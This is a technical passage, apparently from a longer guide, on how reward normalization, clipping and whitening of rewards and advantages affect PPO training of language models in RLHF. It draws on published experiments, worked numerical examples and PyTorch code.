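With larger values of δ, the policy changed more and earned higher rewards in the second half of training, but Zheng and colleagues warn that these rewards don't imply better responses. Even with δ at 0.3, the curves kept drifting upward, which they took as a sign that a longer run would collapse too. A limit of 0.3 is severe, since it would set 76% of scores to either -0.3 or 0.3 if they were normally distributed.

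These experiments don't separate the effect of standardization from that of clipping. Zheng and colleagues tested dividing scores without subtracting a mean or clipping, and standardizing scores with clipping, but they describe no run with standardized, unclipped scores. Since division alone changed nothing and tighter clipping limits kept the policy closer to its starting point, clipping probably caused most of the combined treatment's effect.

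Division had no effect in these runs, but it could still matter in a pipeline with a KL penalty. These runs seem to have had no such penalty, which Zheng and colleagues introduce in their next set of experiments with a coefficient of 0.05. Without it, the reward contains only the score, and Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradients.

Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines:

- scores standardized with running statistics and then clipped
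- a KL penalty at every token
- a value model that starts as a copy of the reward model and trains alone before PPO begins
- value-loss clipping, a gradient-norm limit and a small buffer of past responses
- an additional language-modeling loss on pretraining text.

PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. In English, human annotators preferred its responses to the supervised model's by 62% to 5% on harmlessness and by 44% to 30% on helpfulness. But the supervised model had no PPO training, and Zheng and colleagues did not run PPO-max without score normalization, so these results don't isolate the effect of normalization. They also found that only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for more random outputs, kept training stable for long.

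*Secrets of RLHF* also recommends against combining changes to rewards, advantages and the value loss. In its tests, changing the advantages conflicted with clipping the value loss. Training converged when rewards were divided and the value loss was clipped, and also when both rewards and advantages were standardized and clipped but the value loss was not. PPO-max uses neither combination, since it clips both the standardized scores and the value loss. Its stability may depend on the KL penalty.

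The strength of that penalty depends on the clipping limit δ, which the paper doesn't report for PPO-max. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the largest possible gain in score, 2δ, offsets the penalty for 12 nats of drift if δ is 0.3 and 200 nats if δ is 5.

### Standardized, clipped and min-max scores in one pipeline

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the common treatments directly. They trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. Their reward model agreed with the dataset's labels on roughly 70% of test pairs. All PPO runs normalized the advantages within each batch, clipped the value loss and used a β of 0.005. The paper doesn't report the number of seeds.

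Besides raw scores and scores standardized with running statistics, they tested:

- **Clipping.** The reward is the raw score, limited to one running standard deviation on either side of the running mean. There is no division.
- **Min-max scaling.** The reward is $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, where the minimum and maximum come from all scores so far.
- **Preference as Reward (PAR).** This is their own method. It compares the score with those of $M$ responses from the supervised model to the same prompt, ten by default:

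$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big).$$

Each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would prefer the new response to that reference. The result lies between 0 and 1.

After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy with the supervised model on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 and graded it from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The win rates in the table include a correction for response length:

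| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Average response length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardized | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Policies trained on raw, standardized or clipped scores lost almost every comparison with the model they started from. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, a policy trained on raw scores replied with a meaningless string of ornate technical words.

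Lambert writes in his textbook that bounding rewards between 0 and 1 can help stability and that whitening helps even more, which would suggest the opposite of the ranking Fu and colleagues found. The comparison is not exact, because Fu and colleagues standardized with running statistics instead of whitening each batch, but the gap between 0.03% and 67% is very large.

A difference in KL strength could explain much of this gap. Standardization and min-max scaling are both linear at any given moment, so neither flattens high scores. They differ mainly in the number they divide by. For a typical 2.8-billion-parameter reward model from Huang and colleagues' reproduction, the standard deviation is 1.36, while the scores span a range of 11. Dividing by 1.36 would raise the effective β from 0.005 to 0.007, but dividing by 11 would raise it to 0.055, about eight times as high. If the policy then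 produced a text with a score of 20, the range would grow to 25 and the effective β to 0.125 for the rest of the run.

Another experiment by Fu and colleagues supports this explanation. With raw scores, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the win rate. Capping the score at 5 points had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence for bounded rewards, but they also suggest that a β of 0.005 was too small for raw and standardized scores. The benchmark comparison includes no standardized run with a larger β, so it doesn't show that standardization fails with a suitable β.

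Fu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the value model. Large rewards produce high-variance targets, which are harder to learn, and errors in the value predictions then distort the advantages. The value loss was indeed smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores. They also prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ when every per-token reward is between -1 and 1. At their γ of 0.999, however, this limit is a million. Apart from the KL terms, there is only a single reward between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, which is a much tighter bound.

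Both explanations may be right, since smaller rewards both shrink the value targets and make the KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues found that PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value model, and they take this as evidence for their explanation. But GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation before the KL penalty enters the loss, so shrinking all rewards can't strengthen the penalty. The KL explanation would therefore also account for the weaker benefit.

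PAR does something that no single value of β can imitate. The slope of the sigmoid function determines how much a small increase in the score is worth, and this slope falls as the score rises. With one reference response, the effective β at different scores is:

| Raw score minus reference score | Slope of the sigmoid | Effective β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.75 |

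The policy can learn quickly at first, but gains almost nothing by raising an already high score. This is useful if very high scores are unreliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probabilities matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments fairly well up to about 0.8 and less well above that.

Clipping failed even though a fixed ceiling worked, perhaps because the clipping limits follow the running mean. As the policy finds higher-scoring texts, the limits rise and allow it to continue, whereas a ceiling of 5 stays fixed.

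The experiments also show that the zero point matters when the reward is a sigmoid of the score. A sigmoid of the raw score, without a reference, performed much worse than PAR with one reference response per prompt. Using up to ten references made little difference. An offset changes the slope of the sigmoid, whereas the value model can learn an offset in a linear reward and remove its effect. If the policy's first responses had raw scores of 4.78, the average for Huang and colleagues' largest reward models, the slope there would be about one-thirtieth of the slope at zero.

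Min-max scaling only delayed the decline in win rate, which appeared when Fu and colleagues extended training to a second pass through the data, while PAR's win rate stayed high. They acknowledge, though, that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly makes the choice of checkpoint matter less, so a developer who evaluates checkpoints often and stops in time would gain much less from it than one would expect from the table.

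A second set of experiments compared PAR only with raw scores, using four base models, the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With raw scores, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed. PAR prevented both collapses. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward, so the need for a bounded reward depends on the model. To check the judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses themselves. They agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of the pairs and with each other on 78%.

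### A separate zero point for every prompt

PAR subtracts a reference score and then bends the result. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested the subtraction without the sigmoid. Before PPO, they sampled up to five responses to each prompt from the supervised model. During PPO, they subtracted the average score of these $k$ responses:

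$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,y_j).$$

Hou and colleagues had done the same with one reference response. The noise in that response's score doubles the variance of scores among responses to the same prompt, while averaging five references raises it by only a fifth.

Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B on HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU), with β at 0.05 throughout. UltraRM-13B, a separate reward model, compared the results with ordinary PPO. These are the win rates of the models trained with reference scores:

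| Reference responses | HH-RLHF | Summaries | PKU safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 74.0% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 54.4% | 80.0% | 51.8% |

The two dialogue datasets had 500 test prompts each, so the standard error is about 2 points. The effect on PKU safety is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the effect on HH-RLHF is small. The gain on summaries is clear, although another table in the paper lists it as 74% with the main configuration.

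The choice of judge matters more than the number of references. With PairRM, another reward model trained on the same preference data as UltraRM, as the judge, the win rates were 77% for HH-RLHF and 76% for PKU safety. In a smaller test, people decided the cases in which GPT-4's verdicts were tied or inconsistent. On 100 prompts about harmlessness, the new method won 32% and lost 15% against ordinary PPO, with a standard error of about 7 points on the difference. It also led on helpfulness, but its win rate is 58% in one table and 48% in another. For summaries, the reported wins, ties and losses add up to 103%.

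Results on outside benchmarks were also mixed. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, the MT-Bench score was 6.90, against 6.88 for ordinary PPO. On RED-EVAL, which uses prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of successful attacks fell from 11.6% to 4.3%.

A constant for each prompt doesn't change the ideal optimum, so any improvement must come from the path training takes or from some other change. Shen and colleagues did make another change. They found that subtracting the reference scores acted like a lower learning rate, and multiplied the differences by

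$$c = \frac{\text{running mean of the original scores}}{\text{running mean of the differences}}.$$

This factor also divides the effective β by $c$. Suppose the supervised model's responses score 4 on average. When the two running means are 4.2 and 0.2, $c$ is 21 and the effective β is 0.0024. When they rise to 6 and 2, $c$ falls to 3 and the effective β rises to 0.017. The comparison therefore combines the effect of a separate zero point for each prompt with the effect of a much weaker KL penalty, whose strength changes during training.

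The factor $c$ also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If the original scores averaged −1.5 and the differences averaged 0.2, $c$ would be negative, and PPO would reward the worse responses. Anyone who copies this step should check that both means are positive and not too close to zero.

Shen and colleagues did not compare their per-prompt baseline with a single global constant. Ordinary PPO is a reasonable substitute for the constant, because the value model can learn one within a few dozen batches. The value model can't as easily learn how the general level of the scores differs from prompt to prompt, so the per-prompt method should help with that.

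Shen and colleagues' most useful observation for PPO users may be that the policy learned better once they stopped dividing rewards by a running standard deviation. They report that this deviation kept growing during training, which shrank the rewards. This is the drift described earlier, observed in a real run, and the resulting stronger effective KL penalty could explain the slow learning. They give no figures for this comparison and don't make clear whether the ordinary PPO runs kept the division. If those runs did, part of the reported advantage may come from removing it.

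### Normalizing several rewards within a response

One study with a learned value model did vary the normalization and publish benchmark results for each version, but its rewards have an unusual form. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* gives every short segment of a response its own reward, instead of scoring the response once. The researchers trained Phi3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, in OpenRLHF at its default β of 0.01. They calculated the statistics before PPO from a fixed dataset:

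| Statistics for normalizing segment rewards | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.9% | 25.1% | 7.33 |
| No normalization | 19.6% | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| All segments | 17.3% | 31.3% | 7.14 |
| Last segment of each response | 20.3% | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Separate statistics for each position | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |

The first two columns of results are win rates against each benchmark's reference model, corrected for length on AlpacaEval. Standardizing with a single mean and standard deviation was no better than not standardizing the rewards. The successful version fits the mean and standard deviation as linear functions of the logarithm of a segment's relative position, so it standardizes an opening segment's reward relative to those of other opening segments.

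This result doesn't transfer directly to ordinary PPO, because subtracting a constant has a different effect when a response earns many rewards. Subtracting 0.5 from each segment's reward lowers the total by 10 points for a response with 20 segments and by 20 points for one with 40, which changes the incentive to write long responses. With a single score per response, the same subtraction lowers every total equally. Dividing the rewards changes the effective β here too. The researchers also trained a model with one score per response, which reached 27.1% on AlpacaEval, but they don't compare that setup with and without normalization.

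### Separating normalization from KL strength

A fair test would compare treatments at the same KL divergence instead of the same β setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains why this could work. Its experiments used a second reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgment. Changing the KL penalty changed how far the policy moved, but policies at the same KL distance earned about the same gold score, so a larger penalty acted like stopping earlier.

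If this holds, a normalization that only changes the effective β moves a run along the existing curve of quality against KL divergence. A normalization that also improves the value model or removes misleading high scores should produce a better curve. According to the study, its finding may be sensitive to other settings. A new pipeline would therefore need to be tested at several values of β, with and without normalization.

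Researchers rarely do this, probably in part because it takes a lot of compute. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which proposes an alternative to PPO, reports that a training run takes around five hours on four A100 GPUs and that large sweeps and repeated runs were beyond its budget. Testing two treatments at four values of β with three seeds would take 24 such runs, or about 480 GPU-hours.

A single matched run, with β divided by the same number as the scores, takes much less compute. For Fu and colleagues' min-max scaling, that number would be the current range of the scores. Any remaining difference must come from the value model, clipping or another constant in score units.

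*EasyPPO* (Gonzalez, 2026) leaves the rewards unchanged and normalizes only the value loss. It divides each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's sampled returns, so that prompts with noisy returns don't dominate the updates. This doesn't change the balance between reward and KL penalty. Its best validation scores exceeded ordinary PPO's by a relative 14.9% on a coding benchmark, 2.3% on mathematics and 9.5% on search tasks. But the method also changes the size of the value model's minibatches, and the tasks did not use a reward model trained on human preferences.

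Rescaling the score has a clearer purpose when it is one of several rewards, because β can't set the balance between them. *FLOORA* (2026) used GRPO with three seeds to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model for architectural design. Without normalization, the score grew much larger than rewards limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the designs met far fewer of the geometric and functional requirements. A PPO user who adds a reward model's score to such rewards must also choose how to scale it.

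## Whitening per-token rewards within a batch

OpenAI's 2019 code whitened each minibatch's per-token rewards after subtracting the KL penalty, so the effective β didn't change. But the variant of its whitening function that keeps the mean adds a small constant to every token's reward. When responses differ in length, this constant favors longer responses if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

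### The whiten function

Huang and colleagues reprint OpenAI's function in their guide to the 2019 code. An equivalent in PyTorch is:

```python
def whiten(x, shift_mean=True):
    m, v = x.mean(), x.var(unbiased=False)
    out = (x - m) / torch.sqrt(v + 1e-8)
    return out if shift_mean else out + m
```

The original multiplies by `rsqrt`, the reciprocal of the square root, which is equivalent to dividing by the square root. The constant 1e-8 prevents division by zero.

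By default, `shift_mean` is `True` and the whitening function shifts the mean to zero. Setting it to `False` adds the original mean back after dividing by the standard deviation, so the output has the same mean as the input. The explanatory text in both the guide and Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper mistakenly says that `True` restores the mean. OpenAI used `False` for rewards and `True` for advantages, so a programmer who followed the text instead of the code would get both wrong.

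If a minibatch contained only "Only until noon", the four per-token rewards would have a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.86:

| Token | Per-token reward | `shift_mean=True` | `shift_mean=False` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only | −0.01 | −0.57 | −0.09 |
| until | 0.02 | −0.54 | −0.06 |
| noon | −0.05 | −0.62 | −0.14 |
| (EOS) | 1.97 | 1.73 | 2.21 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.93 | 0 | 1.93 |

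Adding the mean back preserves the total but shifts the zero point of each token's reward. The token "until" had earned a small bonus for becoming less probable than under the reference model, but whitening makes its reward negative whether or not the mean is added back.

### When it runs and on which numbers

For each minibatch, the 2019 code whitened the rewards, computed the advantages from the whitened rewards, and then whitened the advantages too. The whitening function received a table with one row per response in the minibatch and one column per response token, and it computed a single mean and standard deviation over the whole table.

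The code reshuffled the batch before every pass, so if the batch were split into several minibatches, the same response's rewards would be whitened with different statistics in different passes. With one minibatch, as in both of Huang and colleagues' reproductions, the statistics stay the same, so the code needs to whiten the rewards only once per batch.

The standard deviation is less precise than an estimate from 25,600 scores would be, because 512 responses of 50 tokens produce 25,600 per-token rewards but only 512 of them contain a score, and these dominate the variance. If the scores are normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation is typically off by 3%, or by 9% with 64 responses. The whitening function uses only the numbers it receives, so on eight GPUs with 64 responses each, every GPU would whiten with its own statistics unless the program first combined them.

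TensorFlow and PyTorch also compute the variance differently by default. TensorFlow's `moments` function divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values $N$, while PyTorch's `var` divides by $N-1$ unless the programmer sets `unbiased=False`. The guide demonstrates this with a table of three rows and three columns that contains the numbers 1.2, 1.3 and so on up to 2.0. With `shift_mean=False`, three of the nine results are:

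| Input | Dividing by $N$ (variance 0.0667) | Dividing by $N-1$ (variance 0.0750) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.051 | 0.139 |
| 1.6 | 1.600 | 1.600 |
| 2.0 | 3.149 | 3.061 |

With nine numbers, the two standard deviations differ by 6%. With 512 responses of 24 tokens each, the response length in OpenAI's short story continuation tasks, they differ by 0.004%. A faithful reproduction should copy the setting, but the choice can't noticeably affect training at that batch size.

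### What whitening does to a sparse reward

Let $m$ be the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of all per-token rewards in the minibatch. With `shift_mean=False`, a reward $R$ becomes

$$R' = \frac{R-m}{s} + m = \frac{R}{s} + m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

The first term only rescales the reward. The second, $c = m(1-1/s)$, doesn't depend on $R$, so it adds the same constant to every token, including tokens whose original reward was zero. This constant would vanish if $m$ were 0, if $s$ were 1, or if the function only divided by $s$.

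When all responses have $T$ tokens and the KL penalty is negligible, the statistics follow directly from the scores $S$:

$$m = \frac{\text{mean}(S)}{T}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\text{mean}(S^2)}{T} - m^2.$$

Suppose every response has 50 tokens and scores 3. Then $m$ is 3/50 = 0.06, and $s^2$ is 9/50 − 0.06² = 0.1764, so $s$ is 0.42. The constant is 0.06 × (1 − 1/0.42) = −0.083. The reward for each of the first 49 tokens falls from 0 to −0.083, and the last token's reward rises from 3 to 3/0.42 − 0.083 = 7.06. The total is still 3, because the decreases on the first 49 tokens add up to 4.06, the same amount as the last token's increase.

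Longer responses make the last reward more extreme:

| Tokens per response (all score 3) | $s$ | Constant per token | Reward at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | −0.083 | 7.06 |
| 200 | 0.21 | −0.056 | 14.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | −0.029 | 31.61 |

Whitening gives the per-token rewards a standard deviation of 1, but it gives the scores a much larger one. If the scores average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the per-token rewards have a standard deviation $s$ of approximately $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by $s$ gives the scores a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the reward model's original scale. In the 2019 story tasks, OpenAI standardized the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, and reward whitening then raised it to about 4.9.

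Whitening the advantages cancels most of this change of scale for the policy, but the value model learns in the new units because its targets come from the whitened rewards. After whitening over 24 tokens, a value clip range of 0.2 is 4% of the scores' standard deviation. A value model copied from the reward model also starts in the wrong units. In the 50-token example, an accurate copy would predict 3 at the last token, where the reward is now 7.06. With a clip range of 0.2, it would need about 20 batches to reach 7.06.

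### When the constant becomes a price on length

If all responses have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to each (50 × −0.083 ≈ −4.14 points in the 50-token example), so it doesn't change which response is best. Responses did have the same length in OpenAI's 2019 code, which always sampled a fixed number of tokens and continued even after an EOS token.

The value model still has to learn the constant, which adds up to $c$ times the number of tokens left. If its predictions left this out, the advantage at λ = 0.95 would be 1.53 points too low for the first of 50 tokens and 0.08 too low for the last. This error shrinks as the value model learns, although $m$ and $s$ also change from batch to batch.

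Once responses can end early, the constant affects the choice between stopping and continuing. Suppose half of the responses have 30 tokens and the other half 50, all of them score 3, and the statistics cover only real tokens. Then $m$ is 0.075 and $s$ is 0.47:

| Operation on per-token rewards | Total for 30 tokens | Total for 50 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
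| Whitening with `shift_mean=True` | 1.60 | −1.60 | 3.20 |
| Whitening with `shift_mean=False` | 3.85 | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| Dividing by $s$ only | 6.41 | 6.41 | 0 |

The reward model gives shorter and longer responses the same score, but after OpenAI's version of whitening, the shorter ones receive 1.70 points more. This version adds the mean back, which removes about half of the length effect of ordinary whitening. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids the effect completely.

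In the original units of the score, each token lowers a response's total by $m(1-s)$ points, which is 0.04 here. A 50-token response would therefore have to score 0.80 points higher than a 30-token one to earn the same total. At a β of 0.05, the KL penalty would deduct the same 0.04 points per token if every token's log probability were 0.8 higher than the reference model's.

The length effect can also reverse. If all the scores in the example were −3 instead of 3, $m$ would be −0.075 and the constant would be +0.085. The totals would be −3.85 for 30 tokens and −2.15 for 50, so training would favor longer responses.

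$m$ has the same sign as the average total reward after the KL penalty, so centering on reference texts influences whether whitening favors short or long responses. Without centering, the direction could depend on the reward model's random seed. The low and high 2.8-billion-parameter seeds discussed earlier had average scores of −1.46 and 3.31. With average scores like these, whitening would encourage longer responses under the low seed and shorter ones under the high seed.

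A standard deviation $s$ above 1 also reverses the effect. This happens when typical scores exceed about $\sqrt{T}$, which is 7 for 50 tokens and 32 for 1,000. Such scores are unlikely for long responses but possible for summaries. Two sample summaries in Hugging Face's TRL documentation score 3.92 and 6.84. If a whole batch of 30-token summaries scored like these two, $s$ would be almost exactly 1 and the constant would be close to zero. Slightly higher scores would turn the penalty into a small bonus.

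### Padding can cancel the cost

Responses of different lengths have to fit in one rectangular table, so implementations pad the positions after the EOS token. The length effect depends on how they handle this padding.

If padding affects neither the statistics nor the advantages, the penalty applies only to real tokens, as in the example. If padding affects the statistics but not the advantages, the penalty per real token remains but is usually smaller, because the extra zeros reduce $m$. For instance, verl's code for generalized advantage estimation skips the errors and value predictions at masked positions, so a constant added to padding would never affect a real token's advantage.

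The length penalty can disappear if padding positions keep the constant and the program sums rewards over them. A response that stops after 20 of 53 tokens then still receives the constant at the remaining 33 positions. With λ = 1, stopping early avoids none of the penalty. With λ = 0.95 and value predictions of zero on padding, the EOS token's advantage includes the equivalent of only 15.5 of these 33 constants, so stopping early would still avoid roughly half of the penalty for those positions.

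The whitening function that Huang and colleagues published has no mask argument. Their training code could still apply a mask before or after calling it, so the function alone doesn't show whether their runs used one.

### The ablation on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening in their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with and without whitening. They then used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries of validation posts with the human-written references, randomizing the order of the two summaries to prevent a bias toward the first or second.

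With reward whitening, the models won fewer comparisons and wrote shorter summaries. But when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length relative to the reference, the models performed about equally well with and without whitening. They plot the win rates but don't state the size of the difference in the text.

The lower win rate therefore doesn't show that whitening made the models worse at summarizing. In the same experiments, the PPO models' win rate rose with summary length. Huang and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 may just be biased toward longer summaries, or that longer summaries may really be better. GPT-3.5 was told to look for good coverage of the post and no unimportant details, which could favor either length. In the human comparison data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, with medians of 32 and 30 tokens.

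The comparison at equal length also has a weakness, because a model that usually writes short summaries may write long ones mainly for complicated posts. Two models' summaries of the same relative length may therefore come from different kinds of posts. A cleaner test would give both models the same length limit, or reward them for reaching the same target length, and then compare their summaries post by post.

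The results for the smallest model deserve the least weight. The 1-billion-parameter reward models matched GPT-3.5's preferences on only about 40% of summary pairs, compared with 73% at 2.8 billion parameters and 77% at 6.9 billion. A change that helped PPO raise the smallest reward model's score could therefore lower the win rate.

### Could the constant explain the shorter summaries?

Huang and colleagues don't propose a mechanism. The penalty on each token is one possible mechanism, but this is an inference from the formula that no experiment has tested, and it holds only if padding doesn't cancel the penalty.

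The two example posts discussed earlier, whose PPO summaries scored 2.87 and 1.33, suggest how large the effect could be. In a batch of 35-token summaries with an average score of 2, a standard deviation of 1.9 and no KL penalty, ten extra tokens would lower a summary's reward by 0.31 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. A KL divergence of 20 nats would lower the average reward by a point and roughly halve this reduction. The effect on any one summary is small, but it applies to every response in every batch, so it could plausibly shorten summaries over a long training run.

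Early in training, the effect may have had the opposite sign. The supervised model's summaries of the same posts scored −3.42 and −3.99. If the average was −3.7, ten extra tokens would have added a bonus of 0.32 points. Whitening would then have favored longer summaries until the average reward rose above zero, and shorter ones after that. A plot of summary length over training could show whether this happened.

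The mismatch between the whitened rewards and a value model copied from the reward model could also affect length. The value model predicts too low a value at the last token when scores are positive, which makes stopping look better than it is, and the error favors continuing when scores are negative. But this error should mostly disappear within a few dozen of the roughly 1,950 batches, so it is a less likely explanation for the length of the final summaries.

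Two changes to the training runs could test the cost-per-token explanation:

- **Dividing by $s$ without the constant.** If the constant caused the shorter summaries, they should return to the length they have without whitening.
- **Lowering the reward model's bias until $m$ is negative throughout training.** Whitening should then produce longer summaries. The fixed score of −1 for a missing EOS token would have to fall by the same amount, or else unfinished summaries would become attractive.

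*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* provides a partial comparison, since it gave each segment of a response its own reward. In its experiments, models wrote undesirably long responses when rewards were normalized with a single mean and standard deviation for all segments. But so did models trained without normalization, so the subtracted mean can't be the only cause.

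### Current practice

Reward whitening and advantage whitening affect response length differently, although Lambert lists them together. A constant subtracted from each token's reward accumulates because PPO sums rewards over all later tokens, while a constant subtracted from the advantages does not.

TRL's trainer, which Hugging Face based on Huang and colleagues' reproduction, still offers reward whitening through the option `whiten_rewards`, but leaves it off by default. Swift, another training library, has an option with the same name and default. Someone who turns it on for responses of varying length should log the average response length and the average reward per token before whitening. If the length starts to fall when the average reward becomes positive, the constant that whitening adds to each token's reward is a likely cause.

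Hugging Face also benchmarked the trainer, using the 1-billion-parameter supervised model and reward model from the reproduction and training for a million episodes. The published command doesn't set `whiten_rewards`, so with the current default it runs without reward whitening. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries in 64.7% of comparisons, against 33.0% for the supervised model. PPO can evidently improve a summarization model considerably without whitening rewards. But the benchmark includes no run with whitening, and its win rates aren't directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 as the judge.

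## Whitening advantages

Nearly every PPO implementation whitens the advantages of all response tokens in a batch, using their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the value model's predictions are right on average, the advantages average about zero. A mean far from zero therefore mostly reflects an average error in the value model. The standard deviation of the advantages reflects both real differences between tokens and the value model's errors on individual tokens, so it tends to fall as the value model learns. Without whitening, the policy's gradients would shrink as the standard deviation fell, and Adam would adjust to the smaller gradients only slowly.

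The four advantages of "Only until noon" (0.67, −0.12, 0.90 and 0.37) have a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.38. Whitening them on their own gives 0.56, −1.51, 1.17 and −0.22. The EOS token did better than the value model predicted, but PPO now lowers its probability because its advantage is below the mean.

### What whitening cancels

Multiply every per-token reward and every value prediction by the same positive number $a$. The prediction errors become

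$$a\,r_t + \gamma\,a\,V_{t+1} - a\,V_t = a\,\delta_t,$$

and since an advantage is a weighted sum of these errors, it grows by the same factor. So do the mean and the standard deviation, and the factor disappears:

$$\frac{a\hat A_t - a\mu}{a\sigma} = \frac{\hat A_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A constant added to every advantage cancels too, because it raises $\mu$ by the same amount.

The value predictions have to change along with the rewards. If the rewards in the example doubled and the value model stayed the same, the EOS token's advantage would rise from 0.37 to 3.94 − 1.60 = 2.34, whereas it would rise only to 0.74 if the value predictions doubled too. Whitening can't correct this mismatch, so the policy receives distorted advantages until the value model has learned the new scale.

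### What whitening leaves in place

Whitening preserves the balance between the score and the KL penalty when the penalty is part of the per-token rewards. When the penalty is a separate term in the loss, whitening multiplies the effective β by $\sigma$. With β at 0.05, if $\sigma$ fell from 1.5 to 0.5 as the value model became more accurate, the effective β would fall from 0.075 to 0.025 and the policy could drift further. The same applies to any other term in the policy's loss, such as an entropy bonus.

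**The value loss.** The code in verl computes the value targets, `returns`, before it whitens the advantages:

```python
returns = advantages + values
advantages = verl_F.masked_whiten(advantages, response_mask)
```

The value clip range and the value-loss coefficient therefore depend on the reward's scale as much as before. Swapping the two lines would be a serious bug, because the EOS token's target would be −0.22 + 1.60 = 1.38 instead of 1.97, and the value model would learn to predict less than the reward the response received. The value model also could never converge, because whitened advantages have a standard deviation of 1 no matter how good its predictions are.

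Subtracting the mean doesn't remove the uneven errors that an unlearned offset $c$ causes when λ is below 1. Over 50 tokens at λ = 0.95, these errors have a standard deviation of 0.26c. For an offset of 4.78, the average score of Huang and colleagues' largest reward models, that is 1.24. If the real differences between tokens have a standard deviation of 1 and don't depend on position, the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.24²) = 1.60. Whitening divides by this figure, which limits the errors from a large offset but also weakens the learning signal by shrinking the real differences to 63% of their size. The last token's advantage is still 1.9 too high and the first token's 0.9 too low.

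### Which tokens count

An implementation needs a mask to keep padding out of the statistics. This PyTorch function does so:

```python
def masked_whiten(a, mask):
    n = mask.sum()
    total = (a * mask).sum()
    squares = (a * a * mask).sum()
    # with several GPUs, add up n, total and squares here
    mean = total / n
    var = squares / n - mean**2
    return (a - mean) / torch.sqrt(var + 1e-8)
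```

Including four padding positions with an advantage of zero would halve the mean in the example, to 0.23, and lower the standard deviation to 0.35. The EOS token's whitened advantage would then change from −0.22 to +0.40, so PPO would raise the token's probability instead of lowering it.

Padding also inflates the advantages. If the advantages of real tokens average zero and these tokens fill a share $f$ of the table, the standard deviation over the whole table is $\sqrt{f}$ times its correct value. A single long response can make $f$ very small. In a batch with 511 responses of 50 tokens and one of 1,000 tokens, real tokens fill 5% of the table, and whitening without a mask would make every advantage more than four times too large.

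An older version of the PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library imports a function called `masked_whiten`. According to a comment in verl, its advantage code originated in TRL's trainer. The mask in verl excludes padding and, when a model uses tools, the text that the tools return, because the policy didn't write that text.

Masked positions can hold nonzero values after whitening. The function above turns an advantage of zero at a padding position into $-\mu/\sigma$. In verl, several methods without a value model multiply by the mask again after whitening, but the PPO function does not. These values are harmless as long as the policy loss applies the mask, as verl's does. A custom loss that uses these advantages must also apply the mask.

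Pooling tokens also gives long responses more influence on the statistics. Suppose a batch contains a 10-token response in which every advantage is 1 and a 90-token response in which every advantage is −1. The mean over all tokens is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the whitened advantages are 3.0 and −0.33. If each response counted equally, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 1, and whitening would leave the advantages unchanged. Two programs that both "whiten over the whole batch" can therefore weight the same tokens very differently.

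### Minibatch, GPU or whole batch

As with per-token rewards, whitening each minibatch separately can give the same response different advantages in different passes. Consider a batch of four responses with four tokens each:

| Response | Advantages |
|---|---|
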